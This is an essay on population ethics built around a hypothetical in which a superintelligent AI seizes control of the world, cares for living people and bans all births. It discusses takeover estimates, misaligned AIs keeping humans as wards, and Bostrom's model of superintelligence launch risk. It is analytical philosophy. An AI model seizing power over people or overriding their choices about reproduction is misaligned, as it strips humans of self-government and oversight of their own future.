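# A custody that lets existing people live out their lives but permits no new births

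## The custody, its alternatives and the question of whose lives count

Sterile custody is a hypothetical outcome in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about actions that affect how many people will ever live and who they will be. In it, a superintelligent AI takes control of the world, looks after everyone now alive until they die naturally, and prevents all new births. The AI kills no one, but after a little more than a century no humans are left.

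Moral views differ sharply on this outcome. If only existing people count, it is almost as good as a normal human future, because each of them still gets a whole life. If future people count as well, it is almost as bad as killing everyone today, because both prevent nearly all the lives humanity might have contained.

### Four outcomes

Sterile custody can be compared with three other outcomes. In *immediate killing*, the AI painlessly kills everyone now alive at once. In *fertile custody*, the AI takes control and looks after people exactly as it does in sterile custody, but they go on having children, so humanity continues under its rule. In the *ordinary future*, people govern themselves and go on having children.

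Under sterile custody, unlike in the ordinary future, the living lose self-government and no further generations are born. If we compare the two directly, it is hard to tell which difference a person is reacting to. Someone who finds sterile custody horrible may be reacting to humanity becoming the wards of a machine, and might react the same way if births continued. Fertile custody involves the same loss of self-government but allows births. Any difference in value between sterile and fertile custody must therefore come from the people who never live, or from what childlessness does to those who do.

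The case also assumes that lifespans stay roughly as they are. A superintelligent AI might be able to extend lives without limit, and if it did, a ban on births would not end humanity.

Sterile custody does not fit neatly into the usual kinds of extinction. As Torres (2025) explains in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher David Benatar separates "killing-extinction", which is roughly involuntary, from "dying-extinction", which is roughly voluntary. Sterile custody is involuntary, but the custodian kills nobody.

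### Why survival under an AI comes up at all

Some writers on AI risk expect no custody of any kind. Torres notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent, puts the probability of annihilation above 95 percent. An informal estimate from 2025 is much lower, at about 25 percent for literal human extinction if AIs acting egregiously against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. Expected deaths after such a takeover are estimated at about half of everyone now living, based on everyone dying in the cases that end in extinction and around 35 percent dying in the rest (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5).

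An AI with all the power and no wish to keep people alive would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion. Moving them into shelters first would very likely delay that expansion by less than a year, perhaps by less than a month, and would probably use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even to that tiny degree would shelter them. An AI that cared nothing for them might do the same if it expected another party, such as an alien civilisation, to reward it. The estimate puts the probability of a small motive of one sort or another at perhaps 85 percent, then lowers the figure to account for cases in which a small motive would not be enough.

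Critics dispute that an AI that cared slightly about humans would let them survive. A billionth of the reachable universe may still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that mildly preferred living humans to none might prefer a galaxy's worth of something else. Defenders reply that some kinds of caring don't work like that, since people who would spare a weaker population when it takes few of their resources don't usually change their minds when they learn how much they have. The main unresolved question is whether an AI would care in that way. Another worry is that an AI's weak preference about humans would be distorted, so that something other than the people alive today, as they are, would best satisfy it. The critic who raised this worry took both sides to agree that a rogue superintelligence would ruin the future permanently and leave humanity, at best, as something like zoo animals.

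Sterile and fertile custody are both versions of that best case, though more comfortable than a zoo. A need to save resources would not explain a ban on births, because once the AI had spread through space, an entire star for humans and their descendants would take up a negligible share of what it had. The ban might instead come from the same kindness that makes survival plausible, if that kindness amounts to respect for agents who already exist and so does not extend to anyone not yet conceived. But many existing people want children, and a custodian that respected their wishes would have to let them have some.

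Published scenarios come close to sterile custody without reaching it. The nearest is "Descendants", one of the possible aftermaths of superintelligence that the physicist Max Tegmark describes in *Life 3.0* (2017). AIs offer every human a lovable robotic child and phase humanity out through a global one-child policy, while treating people so well that they feel they belong to the most fortunate generation ever. This policy limits births but does not forbid them. In Tegmark's "Zookeeper" scenario, an AI keeps at least a minimal breeding population of humans, for much the same reason that people keep pandas. That scenario is a poorer version of fertile custody.

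The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) describes a possible motive for such a custody in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*. He imagines a superintelligence that respects human interests, studies human experience and concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. He does not spell out a ban on births, but he notes that anti-natalists, who hold that bringing people into existence is wrong, generally do not demand the killing of those already alive. Torres imagines an AI that persuades everyone to stop having children, after which humanity dies out over 120 years.

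Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, imagines a case without AI in which terrorists spread a virus that sterilises everyone it infects but does not otherwise harm their health, and within 150 years no humans exist. Sterile custody combines this forced childlessness with the gentle treatment in Tegmark's scenario. It is a thought experiment rather than a forecast, and it is useful because it separates the fate of living people from whether anyone exists after them.

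### Whose lives count

A *person-affecting view*, as the term is used here, gives less weight, or none, to the good lives of people whose existence is not settled in some specified way. Beckstead calls these people "extra" and sorts the main views by whom they treat as extra, using terms from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The table applies each view to a child who would be born thirty years from now if the AI allowed births.

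| View | Who is "extra" | The child thirty years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | People who do not exist at the time of the choice | She is extra, because she does not exist yet |
| Necessitarianism | People whose existence depends on the choice | She is extra, because a ban would prevent her existence |
| Actualism | People who never in fact exist | She is extra if the AI bans births, and counts fully if it allows them |
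| Comparativism | People who exist in only one of the two outcomes under comparison | She is extra when the comparison is between sterile and fertile custody |

(Presentism here is unrelated to the theory of time with the same name.) Arrhenius (2003), in *The person-affecting restriction, comparativism, and the moral status of potential people*, draws the comparativist distinction between "uniquely realizable" people, who exist in only one of the two outcomes, and people who exist in both. The four views treat a ban that starts today in much the same way, except that under actualism the answer depends on what the AI actually does. The views differ more in other cases.

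Each view has a strict version, which gives extra people no weight, and a moderate version, which gives them reduced weight, for instance by multiplying their well-being by a constant fraction. Beckstead points out that even at a steep discount, the interests of future people may add up to a great deal if there are enough of them. A moderate presentist may therefore reach very different conclusions from a strict one.

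Many people who hold such views also accept *the asymmetry*, the claim that we have reason not to create someone whose life would be bad, but no reason to create someone because their life would be good. On asymmetric versions of these views, a person whose life would not be worth living never counts as extra.

On *impersonal views*, one outcome can be worse than another even if it is worse for no one. The best known is the *total view*, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being of everyone who ever lives. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, write this sum as N × Q, the number of people multiplied by their average quality of life, so a hundred people at level 10 are as good as two hundred at level 5. Adding a happy person raises the total, just as improving an existing person's life does.

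That equivalence also leads to the view's best-known difficulty. If numbers can always make up for quality, for any world of excellent lives there is a better one in which a vast population has lives barely worth living. Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. According to Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, several theorists have hoped to escape it by insisting that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Beckstead doubts that this works, because someone choosing between a distant future of ten billion excellent lives per generation and one of far more numerous, barely tolerable lives is choosing between two sets of extra people, and the standard person-affecting views give no basis for choosing between them.

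Torres makes a different distinction, between going extinct and being extinct. On an *equivalence view*, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early death involved in going extinct. On a *further-loss view*, the absence of humanity afterwards is also a loss. The total view is one further-loss view, but someone could also hold one because they mourn unfinished science or the end of music, without thinking that people who were never born had lost anything.

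### The person-affecting argument

The usual theoretical case for discounting extra people has two premises, and Beckstead traces its earliest version to the philosopher Jan Narveson in 1967.

1. *The person-affecting restriction*: one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone.
2. *The incomparability of non-existence*: existing is not better (or worse) for a person than never existing.

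Suppose the living fare equally well in both custodies. Then fertile custody is not better for them. It is also not better for the children who would be born under it, because they do not exist under sterile custody and the incomparability of non-existence applies. Fertile custody is therefore better for no one, so by the restriction it is not better than sterile custody. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill quote Narveson's slogan for this attitude: "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

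The restriction draws its appeal from cases that have nothing to do with population. If someone calls an outcome worse although nobody loses by it, it is fair to ask whom it is worse for. Or suppose a policy makes two groups equal by lowering the better-off to the level of the worse-off. Equality increases but nobody gains, and many people see nothing good in the change. The restriction explains why, but the total view offers a simpler explanation, which is that the policy is bad because it reduces the sum of well-being.

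The philosopher John Broome gives the standard defence of the view that existence and non-existence cannot be compared in value for a person. If it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no her for it to be worse for. Some philosophers reject this and hold that existence can be better for a person than non-existence. *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction* (Arrhenius 2015) examines the consequences of that position. If existing can be better for a child, then fertile custody is better for the children born under it, and someone could accept the person-affecting restriction and still regret every birth that the custodian prevents.

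Broome's reasoning works just as well with "better" and "worse" swapped: never existing cannot be better for a child than a short life of unrelieved pain. If the child's existence affects nobody else, then creating the child does not make the outcome worse, a conclusion hardly anyone believes. The two premises therefore lead to neutrality about both happy and wretched lives, and the asymmetry needs some other support.

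One attempt appeals to victims. Creating a wretched child gives someone a complaint, whereas not creating a happy child leaves nobody with one. Beckstead answers that the same reasoning works in reverse, since creating a happy child produces a beneficiary and not creating a wretched child does not. Another attempt is to say that a life of suffering is bad for the person living it, without comparing it to non-existence. But then a flourishing life is presumably good for the person living it in the same way, and Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill observe that a view which counts such goods could coincide with the total view.

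This argument fits comparativism more closely than presentism, because it singles out people who exist in one outcome and not in the other. It gives no reason to ignore a future person who will exist whatever anyone does, whereas strict presentism ignores her too. If the ban starts at once, this difference doesn't affect the comparison between sterile and fertile custody, because whether any future person exists then depends on the AI's choice.

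### Two rankings

Strict presentism and the total view can put the four outcomes in the same order and still disagree about where the great drop comes.

On strict presentism, the ordinary future, fertile custody and sterile custody all rank near the top, with little between them. The ordinary future ranks first if self-government is worth more to living people than any health and safety the custodian adds. Fertile custody is better than sterile custody only to the extent that the ban on births makes people now alive worse off. Immediate killing ranks far below all three because it takes decades of life from existing people. This assumes that a painless death harms the person who dies. Epicureans deny this, and a strict presentist who agreed with them would struggle to say whom immediate killing was bad for.

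On the total view, assuming that future lives would be good on balance, the ordinary future and a populous fertile custody rank highest. Self-government matters only so far as it makes lives go better, so fertile custody could rank first if the custodian kept a large humanity flourishing for longer than it would have lasted by itself. A token population in a zoo would rank far lower. Sterile custody is far worse than either the ordinary future or a populous fertile custody. Immediate killing ranks last, but it is only slightly worse than sterile custody, since the remaining years of everyone now alive are few compared with all the years that later generations would have had.

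## The value of eight billion completed lives, in numbers

On the total view, immediate killing is only slightly worse than sterile custody. A rough calculation shows how slight the difference is, and how little weight a presentist has to give future people to reach nearly the same answer. The inputs are the amount of life existing people have left, the amount later generations would have, and a weight for comparing the two. The unit is the life-year, a year lived at about the quality of an average life today.

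### Present and future life-years

The world has about 8.3 billion people in 2026 and a life expectancy at birth of about 74 years, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), a summary of United Nations projections. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses a round figure of 40 for the years the average person has left, which he gets by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73. This is probably somewhat low, because people who have reached 30 have already survived the childhood deaths that pull the average down, but an error of five or ten years would not affect any conclusion here. At 40 years each, 8.3 billion people have about 332 billion (3.3 × 10¹¹) life-years left, an amount referred to below as L.

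The future is much harder to estimate. Writing about nuclear war, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) estimated that some 500 trillion people were yet to come. He assumed a constant population, lifetimes of about 100 years, and a human species that lasts about ten million years, which he took to be typical for a successful species. At 100 years each, those lives would total 5 × 10¹⁶ life-years, which we call F.

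F depends only on how many people are alive at a time and how long humanity lasts, not on the figure of 100 years per life. A constant population lives the same number of life-years per century whether its members die at 50 or at 100. Sagan's numbers imply about five billion people at a time, fewer than are alive now. Even so, F is about 150,000 times L.

### The share of the badness that sterile custody averts

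Immediate killing has a value of zero here, because nobody would live any of these years. The ordinary future is worth L + wF, where w is the weight of a future person's life-year relative to an existing person's. The weight w is 0 under strict presentism, 1 under the total view, and between 0 and 1 under moderate presentism.

Sterile custody is worth L − c − d. Here c is what custody costs existing people in freedom, and d is what the ban on births costs them. If the AI killed everyone at once, the loss compared with the ordinary future would be L + wF. Sterile custody averts this share of that loss:

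(L − c − d) / (L + wF)

Suppose c and d are both zero. On strict presentism, the share is L/L, or 100 percent, so sterile custody averts everything that would have been bad about extinction. On the total view, with Sagan's F, the share is about 0.0007 percent.

A moderate presentist might choose a weight of 0.05, so that twenty future life-years count for as much as one present life-year. Even with this steep discount, the share is still only about 0.013 percent. Beckstead's warning that discounted interests can add up applies strongly here. Someone who cares about future people a twentieth as much as about present people has to regard sterile custody as almost as bad as killing everyone.

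When wF equals L, the lost future is as bad as the loss of everyone's remaining years, so sterile custody averts half the badness of extinction. With Sagan's F, this happens at a weight w of about 1 in 150,000. For custody to avert more than 90 percent of the badness, w would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 million.

So, given a future this long, anyone who calls sterile custody nearly harmless needs to give lives that never start a weight of zero or very close to it. There is a principled case for exactly zero, because if a good life that never starts has no victim, as the person-affecting argument suggests, there is not even a small loss to weigh. However, *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* notes that future lives could contain joy, knowledge, achievement and love, which make present lives valuable. Someone who finds both considerations plausible may compromise on a small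 positive weight, but it is hard to see why that weight should be below 1 in 150,000.

The losses c and d matter a great deal to a strict presentist and hardly at all to anyone else. Suppose existing people would give up a tenth of their remaining life-years to keep self-government (c) and another tenth to avoid the ban on births (d). The share then falls from 100 to 80 percent on strict presentism, and from about 0.0007 to about 0.0005 percent on the total view. The size of d depends on how childlessness would affect the last generation, and c could be negative if people valued the custodian's medicine more than the freedom they lost.

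### Shorter futures

Ten million years may be far too optimistic. If humanity faced a constant 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction every year, it would last only about a thousand years on average. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to around 10.2 billion by the end of the century, so 10 billion is a reasonable round number for a shorter future. The table again sets c and d at zero. In its last row, humanity would have ended after a century anyway, and F excludes the years that people already alive would have lived during that century.

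| Length of the ordinary future | F, in life-years | Share averted at w = 0.05 | Share averted at w = 1 | Weight at which the lost future is as bad as killing everyone alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million years (Sagan) | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.013% | 0.0007% | 1 in 150,000 |
| Ten thousand years | 10¹⁴ | 6% | 0.3% | 1 in 300 |
| One thousand years | 10¹³ | 40% | 3% | 1 in 30 |
| One century | 6.7 × 10¹¹ | 91% | 33% | 1 in 2 |

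On strict presentism, sterile custody averts 100 percent of the badness of extinction in every row. It does badly on the total view in every row, because even one more century would contain about twice as many life-years for new people as existing people have left. The length of the future matters most on moderate presentism. If new people's life-years get a weight of 0.05, sterile custody averts nearly all of the badness of extinction if humanity had only a century left, and almost none if it had ten million years.

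All of this assumes that future lives would be good, and about as good per year as lives are now. If they were half as good, F would count for half as much. If they were bad on balance, F would be negative, and the total view would rank sterile custody above the ordinary future. Someone who accepts the asymmetry would need two weights, a low one for good lives and a full one for bad lives. F also covers only human lives, and whether it should include the lives of AIs is a separate question.

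The formula also assumes that the value of the future grows in proportion to the number of life-years in it, which not everyone who regrets extinction accepts. Sagan also listed other measures of the loss, among them science and culture, the planet's evolutionary past, and the significance of our ancestors, who helped to make a future for those after them. If what matters is that such things continue at all, their value might be a fixed amount rather than a multiple of population. If that amount equalled L, sterile custody would avert half the badness of extinction however long the future was. Someone with this view can therefore regret the end of humanity without holding that the number of future lives determines how bad it is, but they have to say how large the fixed amount is.

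### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known attempt to separate the deaths in an extinction from the loss of the future is Derek Parfit's, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of existing people.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100 percent.

Parfit compared three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

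The formula gives either answer, depending on w. Suppose the survivors in the second outcome rebuild, and the long-run future is as large as it would have been under peace. Peace is then worth L + wF, the second outcome is worth 0.01L + wF, and the third is worth nothing. Peace is better than the second outcome by 0.99L, and the second is better than the third by 0.01L + wF. On strict presentism, the first difference is 99 times the second. On the total view, with Sagan's F, the second difference is about 150,000 times the first.

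Sagan had made a similar point a year earlier. He argued that, if future generations count, the stakes are a million times greater in a war that kills everyone than in one that kills several hundred million. He was replying to people who had argued that killing everyone would be only about ten times as bad.

Parfit's comparison doesn't completely separate the two losses. The step from 99 to 100 percent removes the future, but it also kills the last 83 million people (at today's population). A reader who finds that step terrible may be thinking partly of those people. The step from peace to 99 percent could also remove some of F, because a ruined civilisation might never recover. Both wars also cause burns, radiation sickness and starvation, which can affect how a reader reacts to the whole comparison.

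Sterile custody avoids most of these problems. Immediate killing and sterile custody both end humanity, so they differ in what happens to people now alive. Sterile and fertile custody differ only in the missing births and in d. A strict presentist who thinks sterile custody is much worse than fertile custody cannot be reacting to deaths. They must either believe d is large or give some weight to the missing people after all.

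### A case for superintelligence that counts only existing people

Estimates of what humanity should risk for the sake of superintelligent AI depend heavily on w, the weight given to people who don't yet exist. Bostrom sets w at zero in his 2026 paper, where he asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of existing people count. Much of his earlier work took the impersonal perspective, on which long delays to a technology can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

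He starts from the premise that existing people are not safe without AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a great medical advance everyone now alive will die within decades. He therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

In his simplest model there are two options. One is never to launch, which leaves the average person 40 years. The other is to launch now, with a probability x that everyone dies at once. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent a year, and someone who faced it permanently would live for about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. A launch raises life expectancy if

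(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so the risk x must be below about 97 percent. More generally, if a launch would multiply people's remaining quality-adjusted years by k, the highest risk worth taking is 1 − 1/k. An AI that added only 20 years would give people 60 instead of 40, which would justify a risk of up to 33 percent.

Bostrom acknowledges that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. He accounts for this caution in a later model by giving each extra year of life slightly less value than the one before, at a rate taken from health economics. Applying that rate to the simple comparison lowers the threshold only from 97 to about 93 percent, because the possible gain is so large.

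A more realistic choice is when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before a launch (1/40) and m₁ the risk after a successful one (1/1,400). The probability of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety research advances. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes at time t, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the life they can expect while waiting. The second is the chance that they are still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it comes. The best time to launch is

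t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if that expression is zero or negative. Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year. The best time to launch is then a little under nine years away, when the risk of killing everyone is still 32 percent. Life expectancy at the outset is about 774 years.

In the simple model, a policy that counts only the living eventually reaches its launch date. A year of safety research lowers the risk, and when p₀ is reduced to match, the formula gives a wait exactly one year shorter. One commenter on the paper had worried that the launch would be put off forever, because each year's population would have the same reason to wait as the last.

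### The same model without births

None of these formulas contains a term for births. Suppose a successful launch leads to sterile custody, a case Bostrom does not discuss, in which everyone now alive gets 1,400 years at the same quality of life as before and nobody is ever born again. The condition is still (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk is still 97 percent.

If the custodian gives people only their ordinary lifespans, as in the original case, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 40 > 40, which is false for any positive risk x. The gain in the simple model therefore comes entirely from longer life, not from humanity's continuing. If ordinary medicine could provide the same 1,400 years without superintelligence, the gain from launching would also disappear.

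If everyone in sterile custody faced a constant 1-in-1,400 yearly risk of death, half the population would still be alive after about 970 years, and the last of 8.3 billion people would die after something like 32,000 years. Together they would live about 1.2 × 10¹³ years, or 35 times L. Sagan's F is still more than 4,000 times larger, so even custody with such long lives would avert only about 0.02 percent of the badness of extinction on the total view.

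A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers intended, could also count as a success in the model if it treated the living well. Bostrom notes that x is the probability that everyone dies, and that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. On his assumptions, the tolerable probability of misalignment could therefore exceed 97 percent, and plausibly be as high as 100 percent. A strict presentist would have little reason to fear a misaligned custodian that gave people long, good lives but forbade births.

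### Objections to the model

In the online discussion of the paper, a commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that x can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. In the simple model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people, if the survivors get 1,400 years in each case. The commenter thought nearly everyone would find the second option horrible. Yet anyone who cares at all about later generations should prefer it to the first, because the surviving 3 percent could have descendants. This is Parfit's comparison again, with a probability replacing one of the fractions.

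Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching at a 97 percent risk would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions. It leaves out much that matters, and it was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting a technology proceed, even when the expected outcomes match, and that the second deal leaves people with very unequal lives. These are good reasons not to treat the two deals as morally the same, but they don't answer the other half of the objection, that the first deal risks leaving no descendants at all.

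The same commenter modified the timing model so that existing people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with an initial risk of 50 percent, this fairly small sacrifice would lengthen the wait from nine years to about 22 and halve the risk of extinction at launch, from 32 percent to about 16 percent.

The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper leaves out most of what existing people want, because its models mainly cover the length and quality of their lives. Häggström is alive now and cares about future generations, but the analysis gives that preference no weight. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000.

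A strict presentist can accept this objection without giving any weight to future people. If someone alive today wants humanity to continue, a ban on births frustrates that wish, and the frustration belongs in d. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that people have such preferences. He said that concern for one's children favours a later launch and concern for one's ageing parents favours an earlier one. The preference most relevant to sterile custody is the wish for the world not to end. He thought this wish would need a separate analysis aimed at reducing the risk of extinction, which he had set aside for possible later work.

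Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't discuss consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban on superintelligence, but thinks its builders should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. This objection is separate from the arithmetic, since a gamble could raise everyone's life expectancy and still wrong the people who never agreed to it. Bostrom answered a similar complaint from a commenter by pointing out that a patient can make the final decision about surgery and still want an analysis of the risks. He was not claiming that a social planner should decide for everyone.

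The most heated disagreement was over counting only existing people. Bostrom states that choice openly and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the discussion he added that he would not argue that the stance was correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He said it might be one component of a more plausible and complex view, or one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each moral theory a person finds credible has delegates. He thought it useful to work out what each component implies before combining them.

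Häggström calls this restriction a kind of deniability clause. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim (here, that humanity should move quickly towards superintelligence) and retreats when challenged to a modest one (that a certain set of assumptions favours doing so). A commenter expected other people to quote the paper that way, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. The comparison with surgery invites it. A patient who dies in surgery leaves a world full of other people, but a failed launch in the model leaves nobody, so the comparison holds only for someone who has already decided that this difference doesn't matter.

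The verdict also depends heavily on how someone combines presentism with other moral views. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident in strict presentism and 1 percent confident in the total view, and averages the values the two views assign to each outcome, measured in life-years and weighted by confidence. This is equivalent to giving future people a weight of 0.01. With Sagan's F, that is about 1,500 times the weight at which the lost future becomes as bad as killing everyone alive. Presentism can therefore be the largest part of someone's moral outlook and still have little effect on the verdict. It could have more influence in a moral parliament, where delegates for each view bargain with one another.

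Another commenter thought the stance had no place in decisions for a whole society. The commenter argued that if an earlier generation had reasoned this way, it would have gambled everything on tenuous chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments mostly act on an even narrower basis, since they care rather little even about living people in other countries and spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. The commenter accepted that people don't care equally about the future, but said this is drastically different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive spends their remaining days happily. The commenter predicted that practically any politician would call it catastrophic if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death.

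In the simple model, the difference between caring a little and not caring at all turns out to be very large. Sagan's F comes to about six million future life-years for each person now alive. Suppose that future follows both a successful launch and a decision never to launch. A launch is then worth the risk if

(1 − x) × (1,400 + 6,000,000w) > 40 + 6,000,000w

At w = 0 the highest acceptable risk is 97 percent, as before. At w = 0.05 it is about 0.45 percent, and at w = 1 it is about 0.02 percent.

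These low figures depend on the assumption that humanity would be safe without superintelligence. If humanity faced other dangers that a successful AI could remove, a higher risk might be worth taking for the sake of future people too. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the danger of launching against these other dangers and finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks.

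If success means sterile custody with 1,400-year lives, the left-hand side no longer includes a term for the future, and the condition becomes (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40 + 6,000,000w. If the weight w is above about 1 in 4,400, no launch meets this condition, even one with no risk of killing anyone.

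## Births banned later, or banned because some children would suffer

Views that discount future people disagree more about a delayed ban than about an immediate one. People are born before a delayed ban takes effect, and the views differ on when those people begin to count.

### A ban thirty years from now

Suppose the custodian allows births for thirty years and then bans them permanently. About 130 million babies are born each year, and at that rate 3.9 billion people would be born before the ban. Perhaps six billion of the people alive today would still be living when it began, so those born in the interim would make up about two-fifths of the population. If each lived 74 years, they would live roughly 290 billion years in total, nearly as many as everyone alive today has left.

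On strict presentism, none of those life-years is a reason to wait. A strict presentist would still prefer the later ban for the sake of the living, most of whom would have time to have the children they want. The childlessness would fall mainly on people who have not been born yet and so do not count. In year thirty those people exist. The oldest are almost thirty, many of them want children, and the presentist now has to count their loss. The generations that would have followed still do not count, so the ban is not a catastrophe on this view, but a loss that seemed close to zero at the start is now substantial.

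The change is much larger for a plan that harms the newcomers directly. Suppose the custodian can order today that everyone's medical care be altered from year 31. This will give an extra month of life to each person alive today who is still living then, and take twenty years from each person born after today. The order stays secret, so the same children are born with or without it.

| Group | Number | Effect on each | Total effect |
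|---|---|---|---|
| Alive today and still living in year 31 | 6 billion | One month gained | +0.5 billion life-years |
| Born in the next thirty years | 3.9 billion | Twenty years lost | −78 billion life-years |

A strict presentist who decides today counts only the first row and approves the order. If the order comes up for review in year 30, the same presentist counts both rows, finds a net loss of 77.5 billion life-years, and cancels the order, even though nobody has learned anything new about the plan. The asymmetry makes no difference here either, because a life of 54 years instead of 74 is still well worth living.

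A presentist custodian that foresaw its own change of mind should make the order irrevocable now, even at some loss. By the standard it holds today, cancelling the order later would take half a billion life-years from people who count to help people who don't.

In Beckstead's medical example of the same fault, a presentist has to prefer a programme that stops mothers from passing HIV to children already born over one that protects children not yet born, even if the second would prevent many more infections. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, compares extending an existing person's life from 60 years to 80 with doing the same for someone who does not exist yet but will exist whatever anyone does. He reports that many people find these otherwise identical options equally good.

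If indifference to the ban is a mistake, it is a far bigger one, measured in life-years, than approving the medical plan. Being indifferent means ignoring the whole future, which is 5 × 10¹⁶ life-years on Sagan's figures, while the plan destroys 78 billion. But indifference is easier to defend, because the ban has no victims among the children who are never born. The plan has 3.9 billion victims, who will exist and will die twenty years early because of it. That is worse for them, so the person-affecting restriction does not support approving the plan.

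A presentist might reply that obligations grow as the community grows, much as a couple take on new duties when their child is born. But a couple who plan to have a child may not hide a slow poison in the nursery, even though the child does not exist yet.

Presentism's change of verdict is therefore a worse fault than its indifference to the ban. But the change does much less damage to the claim that sterile custody is nearly as good as fertile custody, because someone can give weight to everyone who will exist anyway and still see no loss in births that never happen. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, a forum post that collects examples against presentism, also concedes that it may be good to improve future people's lives without being good to create more of them.

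### People who will exist in any case

Necessitarianism provides that fix. The children in the medical example are born with or without the order, so a necessitarian counts them from the start and rejects the plan today.

The repair works only if the order is secret. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, points out that most people would never have been conceived if their parents' lives had gone even slightly differently. A policy that changes when people travel, work or go to bed changes which children they have. Those children affect other people's lives in turn, and the effects spread without fading, until the population is made up of quite different people than it would have been without the policy. This gives rise to what Parfit called the *non-identity problem*: a choice can lead to worse lives in the future without being worse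 for anyone who lives them, because those people would not otherwise have existed.

A necessitarian counts only people who will exist whichever option the custodian chooses, which excludes most future people. At 130 million births a year, roughly 100 million pregnancies that will end in a birth are under way at any moment. If the custodian forbids new conceptions but lets these pregnancies continue, the children will be born whether or not there is a ban, so they count. They add a little over 1 percent to the number of people a presentist counts. Hardly anyone conceived much later is certain to exist under every option.

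Under necessitarianism, the case against the thirty-year ban can depend heavily on whether the custodian announces it. If the custodian decides on the ban today but tells no one, the same 3.9 billion people are born over the next thirty years as would have been born without it, and the necessitarian has to count what they will lose by being childless. If the custodian announces the date, couples hurry to conceive before the deadline, different children are born, and the necessitarian leaves nearly all of them out of the calculation. An announcement ought to make the ban easier to bear by giving people time to prepare, but under necessitarianism its main effect is that most of the people who bear the ban no longer count.

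Once the medical plan affects who is born, it resembles Arrhenius's Energy Policy Case. In that case, a policy benefits present people slightly, but its waste makes later people miserable. Without the policy, different people would have been born and had very good lives. Arrhenius uses the case against strict comparativism, but a strict necessitarian has to favour the policy too. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* considers the reverse case, a carbon policy that would be slightly worse for the eight billion people alive now but would give trillions of people much better lives from two centuries on. Those people would be different from the ones who would otherwise have existed, so a strict necessitarian would have to reject the policy.

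So a necessitarian approves the identity-changing version of the medical plan today. By year 30 the children exist and will go on existing whatever the custodian decides next. They therefore count in any decision to cancel the plan, and the necessitarian's verdict reverses, as the presentist's did.

The necessitarian has a better excuse for it. If the custodian had never given the order, these particular children would not have been born, so the order was not worse for them. Parfit thinks this makes no moral difference, and that a policy which greatly lowers the quality of future lives is wrong even if it is worse for no one. The philosopher David Boonin accepts the opposite principle, that an act which is worse for no one cannot be wrong. According to Parfit, Boonin admits that this principle is hard to believe when applied to an energy policy whose toxic waste would kill tens of thousands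 of people five hundred years later.

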